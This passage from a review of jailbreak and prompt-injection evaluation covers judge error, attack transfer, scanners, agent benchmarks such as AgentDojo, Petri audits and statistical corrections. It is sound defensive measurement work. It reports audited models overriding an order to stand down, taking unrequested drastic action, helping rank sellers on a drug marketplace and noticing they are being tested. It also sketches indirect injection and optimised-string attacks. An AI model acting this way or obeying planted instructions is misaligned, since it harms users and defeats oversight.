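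Chao and colleagues think safety patches probably caused the fall, but outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. The fall also doesn't show whether the original 47% was accurate, because a patch that blocks the prompts would remove the judge's false positives along with the real successes.

An ASR of zero doesn't prove that a jailbreak was patched. One popular hand-written jailbreak worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to either OpenAI model, and Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had patched it. But the jailbreak also failed on every request to Llama 2, an open model whose downloaded copies Meta cannot patch.

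Resending old prompts shows whether those exact prompts still work, but not whether running the whole attack again would find new ones that do. Chao and colleagues put a filter for unusual text in front of Vicuna and retried the prompts that had worked without it. The attack success rate of the optimised strings fell from 80% to 3%, while that of the hand-written jailbreak stayed at 90%. An attacker who knew about the filter could have searched for strings that pass it, so 3% is a lower bound on the success rate such an attacker could achieve.

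Users change models too, by fine-tuning them on their own data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained five copies of a small Llama model on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. In their most extreme case, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that a copy fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Random sampling probably explains part of that range, since the copies ran at a temperature of 0.7 and repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave varying scores. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled in every case, including tests with a second model and a second dataset, so a jailbreak that failed before fine-tuning might work afterward.

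In other cases, the jailbreak never worked on the second tester's model. Zou and colleagues, who introduced the string-optimising attack, had reported that its strings transfer from one model to others. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 open models by measuring how much each string raised the ASR above that of the plain request. Strings optimised on the source models Zou and colleagues used worked on some other models but had no effect on several, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Strings optimised on Llama 2 7B did not reliably work on Llama 2 13B, or vice versa.

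The method may explain part of this failure. Strings optimised on the larger Llama 2 raised that model's own ASR by only four points on average, so they had little effect to transfer. The judge was the first version of Llama Guard, which missed 61% of successful attacks in Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges. Missed successes could make transfer look weaker than it was, but they are less likely to explain why several models showed no transfer at all.

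Meade and colleagues reproduced the reported transfer to GPT-3.5 and stress that their results don't contradict the original ones. They dispute the claim that the strings work universally. The successes on GPT-3.5 can be real even though that general claim is wrong.

An attack's success rate still varies widely from one model to another. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, with GPT-4o as the judge. On GPT-5.1, the mean ASR was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. One attack, which uses a second model to search for better prompts, had reached 86% on GPT-4o in the matched test but failed completely on GPT-5.1. The attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 scored 0% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. A single failed transfer is therefore weak evidence about how the attack would do on a third model.

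While building the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some attacks' published ASRs. They offer several explanations. Papers define success differently, and even papers with similar definitions use different methods to judge it. The original target models were often older and may have been easier to attack. Attacks optimised for one model also don't always work on the benchmark's wider range of models.

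They don't report how many attacks fell short or how much each cause contributed. The *Jailbreak Foundry* results support their account, since most published ASRs recurred when the definition, judge and target model stayed close to the original. The difference in definitions can also hide judge errors. Suppose a paper counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, and half of those responses were evasions. A stricter benchmark that excluded evasions would give half the published ASR, even if the model wrote the same responses.

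## Vulnerability scanners, agent tests and automated behaviour audits

An organisation can test a model with a ready-made tool that supplies both the attacks and the judge, instead of rebuilding attacks from research papers. The judge's errors then go straight into the tool's report.

### Garak's detectors against two language models

Garak pairs each category of attack with its own judge, called a detector, usually a string-matching rule. Erez and colleagues checked these detectors in two phases to avoid labelling 23,000 responses by hand.

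In the first phase, Grok-4.1 judged the same responses under general instructions. Its verdicts differed from the detector's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

In the second phase, GPT-5.2 acted as a verifier for the 22 categories. It received the attack's goal, the prompt and the response, but not the two earlier verdicts. The built-in detectors matched the verifier 72% of the time on average, and Grok matched it 89% of the time.

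| Attack category | Built-in detector's agreement with GPT-5.2 | Grok-4.1's agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% |

A detector that agrees with the verifier only 2% of the time probably defines success in the opposite way, since reversing its verdicts would produce 98% agreement. The built-in detectors outperformed Grok in four categories, including Leak Replay and TAP.

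The percentages that the paper calls accuracy measure agreement with another language model. As a check, the first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with the verifier on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, the verifier had accepted an attack that the author rejected. Seven of those ten were in the Encoding and ANSI Escape categories, where the verifier gave credit for partly decoded text. If the verifier is wrong 7% of the time throughout, the detectors' true accuracy could be as high as 79% and Grok's as low as 82%. Grok would still be ahead, but the 7% estimate comes from one person's labels, and that person had worked on the study.

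Erez and colleagues also report that ASRs can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. They calculated this range by taking Grok's ASR in each category and adding and subtracting the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The 59.5% agreement on Topic would give an even wider range, about 40 points each way. These ranges are outer limits, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel in an ASR. They are also based on disagreement between two language models, so they are of little use for judging a scan that uses Garak's own detectors, which disagreed with the verifier far more often.

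Better judging with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost about $15. Replacing only the few worst detectors cost 15 cents and raised average agreement from 72% to 82%. Agreement peaked at 89.9% when 17 of the 22 detectors were replaced. The researchers used the same verifier labels to choose the replacements and to measure the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on a new scan.

### Four scanners and a thousand human labels

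An earlier study from the same company, Fujitsu, relied on human labels throughout. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, 2024) ran Garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models and labelled over 1,000 responses. They give each attack success rate (ASR) a margin of error based on how often the scanner's judge was wrong. The largest margin was 26 percentage points, for one group of Garak attacks, which they equate to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Some margins exceeded the ASR itself. For example, CyberSecEval's code-generation attacks on Command R had an ASR of 10% and a margin of 19 points.

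PyRIT and Giskard, which rely more on language models as judges, had the smallest errors on average. But a few of the published error margins are implausibly small. One is 0.01%, when a single error among 1,000 labels would be 0.1%, so some of these figures may be fractions printed as percentages.

Language-model judges also made errors that a string match could not. Giskard uses a language model to write safety requirements for the system under test, and in one case the model invented a requirement to offer users a reporting mechanism. The target refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, but the judge failed it for not offering a reporting mechanism. In a case from PyRIT, the target gave two answers, a refusal and a set of harmful instructions. The judge classified the instructions as harmful but scored the attack as a failure because it treated any refusal as a failed attack.

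These results describe software from the second half of 2024. The problems with built-in detectors persisted in the newer version used in the later Garak study.

### Checking what an agent did

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a database, so a tester can check what it did instead of interpreting what it wrote. Many agent tests use indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the agent will read during an ordinary task. For example, the bakery might ask its agent to pay an invoice that contains a hidden instruction to email the secret recipe to a competitor.

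*AgentDojo* (2024) pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's task and defines a formal check for each, which inspects the state of a simulated environment. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark has over 900 such pairs, set in office work, banking, travel and team chat. In the bakery's case, the check would search the outbox for a message to the competitor that contained the recipe, so an apology in the agent's final reply would not affect the result.

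However, a state check can produce false positives if its condition is too broad. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, whatever it did with the tool. The user's task often needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and ran the database query its user had asked for counted as compromised.

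Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs with a stricter rule that also checked what the agent had passed to the tool, such as the address on an email. The attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. Only three of the original 56 findings were real, a precision of 5%. The stricter rule could miss an attack that reached the same goal in an unexpected way, but the original rule had produced the 53 rejected findings without checking what the agent passed to the tool.

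Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe the same flaw in Agent Security Bench, which counts any use of an attack tool as a success even if the tool does something harmless. They built a filter that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. The filter lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate on the benchmark from 69% to 16%, and they attribute the remaining 16% to tools that were harmless or looked harmless.

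Attacks can also fail to reach the agent. In 39 of the 43 attack scenarios that Shaw audited, the software never planted the hidden instruction, because it recognised only four exact descriptions of where to put it. This would normally make an agent look safer than it is, but with scoring by tool name, an agent could count as compromised by an attack it had never seen. One open model's reported ASR was 62.8% under the old set-up and 0% under the corrected one, in which it read the planted text in 41 of 43 scenarios and never obeyed it. Zero successes in 43 tries is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and these attacks were not adapted to the model.

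Broken tasks also distort the measure of whether the agent still does its job. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that AgentDojo's planted text sometimes overwrites content the user's task needs. When this happens, an agent that ignores the attack still fails the task, so the attack appears to have disrupted its work.

State checks also miss harm that nobody anticipated, which is why *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes programmatic checks as precise but brittle. If the bakery's agent published the recipe on the shop's website, a check of the outbox would miss it.

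### Agents that fail to carry out the attack

An agent may try to obey a hidden instruction but make a mistake. If the bakery's agent tries to send the recipe but mistypes the address, the outbox check records a failed attack, just as it would if the agent had ignored the instruction. AgentDojo partly addresses this by also giving the agent each attacker's task as an ordinary request, to test whether it can do the task.

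That baseline can change how a tester interprets the ASR. Suppose the agent completes the attacker's task 40% of the time when its user asks for it openly, and half as often, 20% of the time, when the request is hidden in an invoice. As with the chatbot's recipes, a more capable agent would have a higher ASR even if it were no easier to fool.

Other benchmarks record the attempt separately. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, distinguishes partial progress from completion of the attacker's goal. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of computer-using agents, has a separate verdict for failed execution. Testers can also mistake a fault in the test environment for incompetence in the model. Shaw found that one model, which earlier results had suggested could not use tools at all, was fully capable of using them once the files and records in the test matched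 the tasks.

Newer tests make it harder to tell whether an agent that follows an instruction has been successfully attacked. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, and some of the third-party instructions in them are helpful. An agent can't pass by ignoring everything it reads, so a check that counts every followed instruction as a successful attack will produce false positives.

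### Judges that read the action log

A language model can instead read the full record of an agent's actions and decide whether the attack worked. For most of its tasks, *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* gives the judge a description of the actions that count as a successful attack, so the judge doesn't have to supply its own definition of harm. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), *LPS-Bench* and *SIRAJ* (2025) report how often such judges agree with people.

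| Benchmark | Action logs compared | Human reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMA-SafetyBench* | 300 | Three security researchers | 96.7% |
| *LPS-Bench* | 210 | Two annotators, where they agreed | 96.2% |
| *SIRAJ* | 100 | Human labels | 94% |

These rates are higher than most rates for judges of chatbot replies, perhaps because an action log contains definite events. But each benchmark's developers checked their own judge on their own data. The LPS-Bench comparison also leaves out six logs on which the two annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge. If the judge had been wrong on all six, agreement would have been 93.5%.

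A judge's precision depends on how many attacks succeeded, as well as on how often the judge agrees with human labels. The GPT-5 judge in MMA-SafetyBench disagreed with the human labels on ten of 300 logs, mostly in borderline cases between refusal and partial compliance. If all ten errors were false positives and 150 attacks had really succeeded, 6% of the successes it reported would be false. If only ten attacks had succeeded, half would be false.

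### Audits in which one model probes another

Some tools look for bad behaviour that no attacker asked for, such as lying to a user. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which automates this search using an auditor model and a judge model. A person writes a short instruction, for example to test whether the target model will conceal a mistake. The auditor then invents the setting, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. The judge scores the conversation on dozens of traits, including deception, cooperation with misuse and a general trait called "concerning". Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

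The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that a model's average depends on how many of the scenarios could elicit the behaviour at all, and that this number is largely arbitrary. The general score picks up large differences. In tests on local models, *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that it almost perfectly separated ordinary models from copies with their safety training removed (AUROC above 0.99). Those two groups are easy to tell apart, and the result doesn't show whether an individual high score is right.

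Published comparisons with human scores are small. For *Bloom*, a companion tool that measures one chosen behaviour, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and tested 11 models as judges. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human labels best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 (1 means that the judge and the humans ranked the transcripts in the same order). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. The team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' errors, which probably improved their results.

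A high correlation doesn't rule out scores that are consistently too high. Bloom counts a behaviour as present when the score is at least 7 out of 10. A judge that added two points to every 5 and 6 could keep the transcripts in nearly the same order but turn borderline cases into findings. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, middle and high score bands, and found the best agreement in the low and high bands. The few large disagreements involved things like heavy jargon and borderline behaviour, with no consistent pattern.

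In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) checked Petri's judge on one trait, whether the target says it is being tested. One of them rated 65 transcripts.

| Judge | Traits scored per call | Correlation with human ratings | Average error on the 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | One | 0.82 | −0.2 |
| Opus 5 | All | 0.76 | −1.0 |
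| GPT-5.5 | All | 0.49 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | All | 0.16 | −2.8 |

Petri scores all the traits in one call by default. In this comparison, that made the scores too low, so the judges produced more false negatives than false positives on this trait. The comparison may make the judges look more accurate than they are, because it includes only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, and the human rater read the judges' explanations before giving a rating.

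Ahlqvist and colleagues had no human ratings for the "concerning" score, and two strong judge models could differ sharply on the traits it is based on. One such trait is putting a user's wishes above the developer's instructions. On one set of Opus 4.8 transcripts, Opus 5 never scored this trait above 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored it 5 or more 17 times, typically where Opus 5 had rated the model's conduct admirable.

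### False alarms from artificial scenarios

A finding can mislead even when the judge describes the transcript correctly, because the auditor invented the situation. Anthropic found that models playing company agents sometimes tried to report wrongdoing that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the sea. The attempts were real, but the models may have been following a familiar story about whistleblowers rather than trying to prevent harm.

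Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how artificial Petri audits look by showing each target model an audit transcript beside one from real use and asking which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10% of the time, Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. The researchers then had the target criticise each of the auditor's moves before the auditor made it, which raised these rates to 26%, 7% and 6%.

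GPT-5.5 looked better in the more realistic audits. Five of its transcripts scored at least 5 for unrequested drastic action, compared with 13 in the original audits. In one original scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored a power station, found evidence of falsified emissions data, alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down. In the realistic version, it raised a single alert through the approved channel and left the rest to management. But that version had no permit breach, no imminent false report and no order to stand down, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would act in a real emergency like the one in the original scenario.

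Artificial scenarios had concealed failures by the Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times when the auditor openly told it to sell drugs on an illegal marketplace. When the same marketplace looked like an ordinary shop and the customer wrote like a normal shopper, the model searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers before stopping. Its transcripts with a score of 5 or more for going along with such requests rose from 4 to 19.

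When the auditor could restart a conversation and try other routes, the researchers could keep the most concerning of about eight branches for Sonnet 4.6. Those branches scored higher but looked far less realistic. The highest of several imperfect scores is also more likely to be an overestimate by the judge, much as it is when a jailbreak test allows repeated attempts.

### How much people read

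Petri is designed for human follow-up. The judge's scores bring the most concerning transcripts to the top, and Anthropic says the tool is most valuable when researchers combine the scores with careful reading. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how many transcripts its staff read or how many high scores they rejected.

The Petri 2.0 tests show why it matters to read transcripts as well as scores. Each target model produced 362 transcripts, and three judges scored each one. After changes to make the scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. This looked like better behaviour, but when Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they concluded that some of the models had probably not noticed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among more routine material. Someone who read only the highest-scoring transcripts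 would catch false alarms but could easily miss this, because a model that does not notice the opportunity gets a low score.

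## Checking findings and correcting the estimate

Jailbreak tests have the same problem. A person who reads only the findings can catch false positives but will never come across a success that the judge missed. An audit that measures both errors has five steps:

1. Define success in writing, including how to treat borderline cases such as partial answers.
2. Save every response with the judge's verdict on it.
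3. For each pairing of model and attack, draw one random sample from the responses the judge accepted and another from those it rejected.
4. Have people label both samples without seeing the judge's verdicts.
5. Scale the counts up to the full test, then estimate precision, FPR and TPR.

Suppose a test produces 10,000 responses, 200 of them real successes, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. It accepts 670 responses and rejects 9,330. The tester labels 200 responses from each group and finds 54 real successes among the accepted responses and none among the rejected ones. The estimated precision is 54 / 200, or 27%.

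The judge accepted 146 of the 346 failures among the 400 labels. That is 42%, far above the real FPR of 5%, because accepted responses make up half of the sample but only 7% of the test. Scaled to the whole test, the 146 accepted failures represent about 489 false positives and the 200 rejected failures represent 9,330 correct rejections, so the FPR is 489 / 9,819, or 5.0%. Error rates from a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses apply to the whole test only after this scaling.

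Missed successes are much harder to measure. In the example, the judge missed 20, or about one in every 470 rejected responses. A sample of 200 rejected responses would include at least one of them only 35% of the time, and the tester would need to sample about 1,400 for a 95% chance. If the tester finds none in 200, the judge could still have missed successes in up to 1.5% of rejected responses. That would mean 140 missed successes and a TPR of 56%.

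A tester can save some effort by splitting the rejected responses into groups, such as plain refusals and everything else, and reading more of the second group. This works as long as the tester reads some responses from every group and scales each group's results separately.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* skipped the responses the judge rejected, which reduces the labeling needed but measures only precision. Suppose that in each of two tests with 1,000 responses, the judge reports 67 successes and people confirm 18. If the judge missed two successes in one test and 100 in the other, the true success rates are 2.0% and 11.8%, yet the labels are the same in both tests.

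### Working back to the true rate

With the judge's error rates in hand, a tester can reverse the formula for the expected ASR. Written as

$$\text{ASR} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\cdot\alpha$$

it can be solved for the true rate by subtracting the FPR and dividing:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. For an ASR of 6.7%, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, it gives 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%, the true rate in the example.

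The corrected rate depends heavily on the FPR. If the tester had estimated the FPR at 0.03, the corrected rate would be about 4.3%, and at 0.06 it would be about 0.8%. At 0.07 it would be slightly negative, which is impossible for a true rate, so testers report such results as zero. The TPR matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the corrected rate only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

The denominator, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J, which is about 1.2 when J is 0.85 and 5 when J is 0.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends checking J before trusting any corrected figure.

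### How uncertain the corrected rate is

A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to cover two sources of chance: which responses the judge scored, and which responses people labelled. For $n$ judged responses, $m_1$ labelled successes and $m_0$ labelled failures, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \alpha^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

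The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate, with slight adjustments for small samples. In the paper's simulations with 200 labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored judge error almost never did.

If the tester in the running example has 10,000 judged responses and labels for 100 successes and 100 failures, the interval is 2% plus or minus 5 percentage points. Judging a million responses would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the FPR. Labelling 1,000 failures instead of 100 would narrow it to plus or minus 1.7 points.

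When successes are rare, then, most of the labels should go to failures. The paper's rule for dividing them,

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\text{ASR}} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}}$$

gives about ten labelled failures for every labelled success here. The paper also has an example in which about 200 labels bring the whole interval under ten points. That may be enough to compare weak models, but it is far too wide for a true rate of 2%.

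The same uncertainty matters when a tester wants to show that a true rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into a limit on the measured ASR, then lower it to allow for chance. With the example judge, a true rate of 5% gives an expected ASR of 9.25%. With 1,000 randomly chosen human labels, including 50 successes, a model passes at the usual 5% significance level only if its ASR is below about 8.0%. With a tenth as many labels, the threshold drops to about 5.6%, and the model with an ASR of 6.7% fails, although its true rate is only 2%.

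### Prediction-powered inference, and when to skip the judge

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. A random sample of labels also shows directly how common successes are, and prediction-powered inference makes use of that. People label a random sample that the judge has also scored, and the tester subtracts the judge's average excess from the ASR on the remaining responses:

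$$\alpha = \text{ASR} - (\text{judge's rate in the sample} - \text{human rate in the sample})$$

If the judge accepts 6.7% of the sample and people accept 2.0%, the excess is 4.7 points. Subtracting this from an ASR of 6.9% on the other responses would give 2.2%.

A tuned version starts from the human rate and adds only part of the judge's information:

$$\alpha = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{ASR} - \text{judge's rate in the sample})$$

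Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the plain method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is smaller for a worse judge.

The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* show how much these choices matter. The table gives roughly how many randomly chosen responses humans would need to label for an interval of plus or minus one percentage point, assuming a true rate of 2%, a TPR of 0.90 and 10,000 other responses scored by the judge.

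| Method | Judge with an FPR of 5% | Judge with an FPR of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3,850 | 360 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 2,470 | 290 |
| Human labels alone | 750 | 750 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 590 | 240 |

With the weaker judge, two of the three corrections need more human labels than a tester who ignores the judge completely. Even the tuned method saves only about a fifth of the labelling. The better judge cuts it by about two thirds. (These are rough figures. A sample of 240 would contain only about five successes, too few for the usual interval formulas to work well.)

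*How to Correctly Report* shows when a Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than human labels alone. For the judge with an FPR of 5%, it is more precise only when the true success rate is between about 8% and 87%. The paper also tested judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. None of the seven judges was accurate enough there to improve on human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

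A tester who only wants to know a well-defended model's success rate may therefore do better to have people label a random sample of responses. The judge is still useful for finding successes, since 750 random responses would contain only about 15.

### Borrowing labels from another model

Prediction-powered inference needs labeled responses drawn from the same mix as the test responses. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use labels from a different mix, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same on both mixes.

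Suppose the tester corrects the well-defended model's 6.7% ASR using labels from a weak model on which half the attacks succeed. The judge's ASR for the weak model is 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference would add those 2.5 points to the 6.7% and give 9.2%, which is further from the true 2% than the uncorrected figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 2%.

That advantage disappears if the judge errs at different rates on the two models. In a question-answering example from *Bias and Uncertainty*, two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

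| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared labels made the comparison worse, giving a result in the wrong direction with unwarranted certainty. Separate labels removed that false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but was still about ten points too high, and its interval did not contain the true difference.

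A red-team test could go wrong in the same way, because judges' error rates also vary between target models and attacks. To find out whether two models can share labels, a tester first needs some labels from each, which reduces the saving. Even then, a small measured difference in J does not make sharing safe, according to the paper. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal and their J values were not clearly different, yet shared labels still produced a confident lead for Qwen.

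### Multiplying by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying ASR by precision. When each response gets one verdict, the product is the share of all responses that the judge correctly flagged, or TPR·α. In the running example, it is 6.7% × 27%, or 1.8%, slightly below the true 2% because it leaves out successes the judge missed. This correction needs no labels for responses the judge rejected, so it is a reasonable way to report how many successes people could confirm.

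The precision has to come from the same model and attack. If a tester applied the 27% precision to the weak model's ASR of 47.5%, the corrected ASR would be about 13%, even though half the attacks had worked.

The method is less reliable when a request counts as broken after one success in many tries. Suppose the judge flags at least one response for 50 of 100 requests, and 22% of the flagged responses are real successes. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 11% of requests were broken. But if each of the 50 requests has 13 flagged responses and the judge's errors are independent, about 48 of them will have at least one real success, which makes the true rate about 48%. If the flagged responses to each request are either all real or all false, 11% could be right.

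The corrected ASR can also be too high. If ten of 100 requests each produce 96 real successes and 40 others each produce one false positive, precision is 960 / 1,000, or 96%. The corrected ASR would be 48%, although only 10% of the requests were really broken.

The correction that moved Best-of-N from first place to last in *A Coin Flip for Safety* works for an attack that stops at its first flagged response, but may underestimate the success of one that collects many. A better approach is to draw a random sample of the requests counted as broken and read the flagged responses to each until one proves real. Multiplying the ASR by the share of sampled requests with a confirmed success then estimates how often the attack really succeeded across all requests.

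The Rogan–Gladen correction has a similar limitation. With ten tries at each request, an FPR of 5% per response can become 40% per request. A tester who reports an ASR per request therefore has to measure the judge's error rates per request too, with the same number of tries.

### Judges that work in smaller steps

Corrections work better with a better judge, and several recent designs try to improve the judge's verdict by breaking it into parts. JADES, the judge that agreed best with human labels in Mu's comparison, first splits the test request into weighted sub-questions. It then finds the sentences in the response that bear on each sub-question, scores each answer on a five-level scale and adds up the weighted scores. A total from 0.25 up to 0.75 counts as a partial success, and 0.75 or more as a full one.

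For the bakery's secret recipe, the parts might be the ingredients and amounts (weight 0.5), the method (0.2) and the baking time and temperature (0.3). A response that gives only the correct time and temperature would score 0.3 and count as a partial success. If the tester counts partial successes, as Mu did, this response is a finding, even though it doesn't give enough information to bake the bread. The weights and the cutoff are part of the definition of success.

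The score depends on whether the response answers the parts of the request, so a confident wrong answer could still score well. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extension that checks the response's claims against Wikipedia before scoring. That could catch a wrong baking temperature, but not an error in a secret recipe, which Wikipedia would not contain.

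JailMeter tries to remove distracting text before the verdict. One language model cuts the response into small units of meaning, and another selects those that bear on the request. Two more models then score the selection from 0 to 1, one for how fully it answers the request and the other for how little unnecessary text it contains. Huang and colleagues combine the two scores as

$$\text{quality} = \text{relevance} - \beta\,(1 - \text{conciseness})$$

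where $\beta$ sets the penalty for unnecessary text. The selecting model revises its choice in response to this feedback until quality stops rising or the process reaches its limit on rounds. A final model sees only the request and the selected evidence, and decides whether the answer is complete.

If the chatbot hid the recipe inside a story about an old baker, the selection should keep the flour and the oven temperature and drop the story. The selection also gives a human reviewer less to read. But the final model can't recover anything an earlier one wrongly removed, such as a sentence that reverses the meaning of an instruction. Running so many models is also slow, so Huang and colleagues trained a single model with 7 billion parameters to produce the evidence and the verdict in one pass. They trained it on JailMeter's labels, so it could have picked up JailMeter's mistakes.

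### Guessing the request from the response

In Davis and colleagues' reconstruction game, a language model sees only the response and writes down the request that the response would answer. The model must ignore anything the response merely repeats or refuses to provide. If nothing is left, the attack counts as a failure.

Otherwise, the model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. In a fresh call for each decoy, it chooses whether the decoy, the reconstructed request or neither asks for the same thing as the original. The attack counts as a success if the model chooses the reconstructed request in at least three of the five calls.

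Suppose the bakery's chatbot replies, "Bakers guard their recipes. Keep yours in a locked drawer." The reconstructed request might be "How can I keep a recipe secret?" This has the same topic as a request for the recipe but a different aim, so it should lose.

The game made results depend less on the judge model. The string-optimising attack's ASR had gone from 6% to 88% when only the judge model changed. With the game, its ASR was 36%, 42% and 48%, which cut the spread from 82 points to 12. Each figure covers only 50 requests and comes from a separate run of the attack. For the other three attacks in that comparison, the game's spread was between 16 and 28 points.

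Closer agreement doesn't mean the ASRs are right. Nobody labelled the responses behind those figures, but Davis and colleagues tested the game on two older sets of human-labelled responses.

| Judge model in the game | TPR, StrongREJECT responses | FPR, StrongREJECT responses | TPR, HarmBench responses | FPR, HarmBench responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 66% | 11% | 64% | 9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 57% | 9% | 39% | 5% |
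| Gemma 4 12B | 70% | 9% | 71% | 7% |

The game missed between 29% and 61% of real successes. Many harmful answers contain too little detail for a model to work out the request. Davis and colleagues call the method deliberately conservative, and it almost never mistook a refusal for a success, but about a third of its findings on the StrongREJECT responses were false. With Qwen as the judge model, the plain question had a much lower false positive rate on those responses (0.6%) but found only 3% of the successes.

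The attack's true success rate remains uncertain even after we use these error rates in the Rogan–Gladen correction. The three corrected ASRs range from 54% to 68% with the error rates from the StrongREJECT responses, and from 55% to 92% with those from the HarmBench responses. The raw ASRs are probably too low, but we would need labels for this attack's own responses to measure by how much.

The decoys affect the balance between missed successes and false positives. When Davis and colleagues replaced 40% of the words in the decoys with words from unrelated ones, the TPR with Ministral on the HarmBench responses rose from 39% to 53%, while the FPR rose only from 5% to 7%. All three judge models were small, so larger ones may miss fewer successes. Davis and colleagues advise against using the game alone to certify that a model is safe.

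### Votes among judges

Another option is to have several judges vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 57% of the time.

It matters even more that judges err independently when successes are rare. Suppose two judges each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and a finding counts only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, the combined FPR falls to 0.25% and the combined TPR to 81%. At a true success rate of 2%, precision would then rise from 27% to about 87%, but it would stay at 27% if the judges always made the same mistakes.

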